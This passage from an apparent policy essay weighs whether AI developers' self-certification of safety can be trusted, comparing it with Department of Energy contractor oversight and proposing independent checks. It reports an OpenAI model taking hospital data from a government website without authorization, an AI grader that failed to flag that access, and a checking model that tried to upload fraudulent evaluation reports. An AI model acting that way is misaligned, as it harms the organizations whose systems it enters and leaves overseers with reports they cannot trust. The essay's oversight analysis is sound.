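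Searching so many records requires automated tools, which can miss violations or try to falsify results. Financiarul describes a case in which an OpenAI model took hospital data from a government website without authorization, and another AI model grading its work did not consistently flag the unauthorized access. In an incident on October 6, a model assigned to automated checking tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results. A contractor's checklist can be useless, as Sandia's was, but it cannot falsify its own answers, as an AI grader might. If a developer's certificate depends on AI graders, someone has to test the graders too.

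The remaining premise, about outside checks, is mostly true in the United States and less so in the EU, where the Commission can test models and impose large fines. People with no official role also provide some outside checks on developers. Hugging Face detected its own breach, and journalists revealed Google's. These checks are unreliable, since the two organizations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email.

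The record suggests that a developer's certificate is useful evidence about common problems that its staff look for, but weak evidence that rare, serious problems are absent unless someone independent has searched for them.

### Commercial motives

Defenders of self-certification can reply that AI companies have much stronger reasons to be careful than contractors do. A contractor with a poor rating loses part of one year's fee, while an AI company that causes a disaster could lose its customers, its investors and perhaps its business. The Hugging Face breach did set OpenAI back, leading it to pause some development work for two weeks and delay a model.

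The reply has some force, but contractors also had a lot to lose. The department replaced the company that ran Y-12 after the break-in, yet the risk of losing the contract had not ensured that the cameras worked. A manager deciding at night whether to stop a test is probably thinking about the test rather than the company's future.

AI companies also have a strong reason to move fast. Bonta claims that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which the company disputes. The harm in these incidents fell on organizations that had not bought anything connected to the test. Hugging Face and the Australian government could complain or sue, but a company loses customers only if they hear about the harm and care.

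Commercial pressure works best after disclosure, so it cannot replace a duty to disclose. Google told the affected companies and apparently would have told no one else. Even OpenAI's new outside assessments followed political pressure, and OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord.

### Legal duties

Critics of self-certification can argue the opposite. Contractors failed even though they had to log their problems, open their records and accept federal inspectors, so AI developers with fewer duties should do worse. The table supports this argument on logs, access and inspection, but an AI company in the EU is in a harsher position than a contractor on fines.

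Weaker duties also change what a certificate means. A contractor certifies that it follows the department's rules, but a developer in California mostly reports on its own framework. A larger fine for false statements would therefore not make the developer's certificate more informative.

Fewer duties could make a developer more willing to report, though, because it has no award fee to lose. OpenAI published 19 incidents partly because it believed the industry had no clear standard for reporting them.

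After OpenAI's disclosure, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, other states asked it to preserve documents, and California filed a suit citing at least 80 incidents. OpenAI complained that the suit singles out one company for a challenge every major laboratory has identified. The states may be right to investigate, since disclosure should not excuse the breaches. But a rival that saw this could reasonably decide not to disclose an incident that did no visible damage. The energy department reduces this problem by giving credit for self-reporting.

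### When self-certification would carry weight

The failures at contractors and AI developers suggest what would have to change before a regulator could rely on a developer's own certificate. These changes come from a few cases, and nobody has tested them together.

Someone other than the developer should decide in advance what counts as passing. The energy department's Environmental Management field offices had no such standard when they declared contractors' systems effective. For AI, a regulator could set the test result that obliges a company to add a safeguard. Neither Illinois nor the White House accord does this. The EU's code of practice gives regulators a shared text to judge companies against, but test thresholds matter more.

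Developers should log small problems and near misses, and rank them by the harm they could have caused. One contractor ranked a near miss with a falling object too low, and had two more near misses within three months. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June 27 alert. Google saw no need to publish because there had been no damage. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as "low," though it led to a national inquiry hearing and an apology. The checker also needs to see the log, including entries the developer considers trivial.

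Outside assessors should choose what they examine. Y-12's contractor chose the scenarios that tested its guards, and guards there received the questions for an inspection in advance. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to one week, and Apollo has to agree on its subjects beforehand. A developer has good reasons to protect model weights and dangerous methods, but it can do so by controlling where assessors work. If it also picks the dates, assessors cannot find out what it missed outside those dates. Assessors should also search a random sample of raw test records and compare what they find with the developer's log.

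An AI developer's certificate should cover its suppliers. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the contractor received sealed drums and could not have found the dangerous mixture by checking its own work. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access in an environment supplied by Irregular, and neither company knew this was false. Sabin's account of the cause comes from an unnamed source, who told her that the AI laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Several developers used Irregular, so one outside check of it could have protected them all.

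Developers should search their old records on a fixed schedule, without waiting for a scandal. Contractors left some issues in draft for up to a year, and Anthropic's records held evidence of a breach from April until July. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware would not have shortened either delay. A regulator could require developers to search all high-risk test runs within, for example, 30 days of each run, and treat a failure to search as a violation. In the Medicare case, such a search would have found the June 19 access by July 19, if the tools had recognized it.

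Whoever receives the reports needs the staff and authority to act on them. Federal officials at Y-12 had the daily list of failures but believed they could not intervene. OpenAI sent its Medicare notice to a public inbox, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days. The delay did no known harm because the breach was months old, but the day and a half in the inbox could have mattered a great deal if an agent had still been inside the system.

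Finally, a developer should lose more by hiding a problem than by reporting it. Under the energy department's penalties, a contractor can lose less by staying silent about a short violation than by reporting it, if discovery is unlikely. Silence about a harmless-looking incident probably looked even more advantageous to an AI developer in 2026. A state could reduce penalties for prompt reports, as the department does, and fund enough independent searching that a company could not count on keeping a problem hidden.
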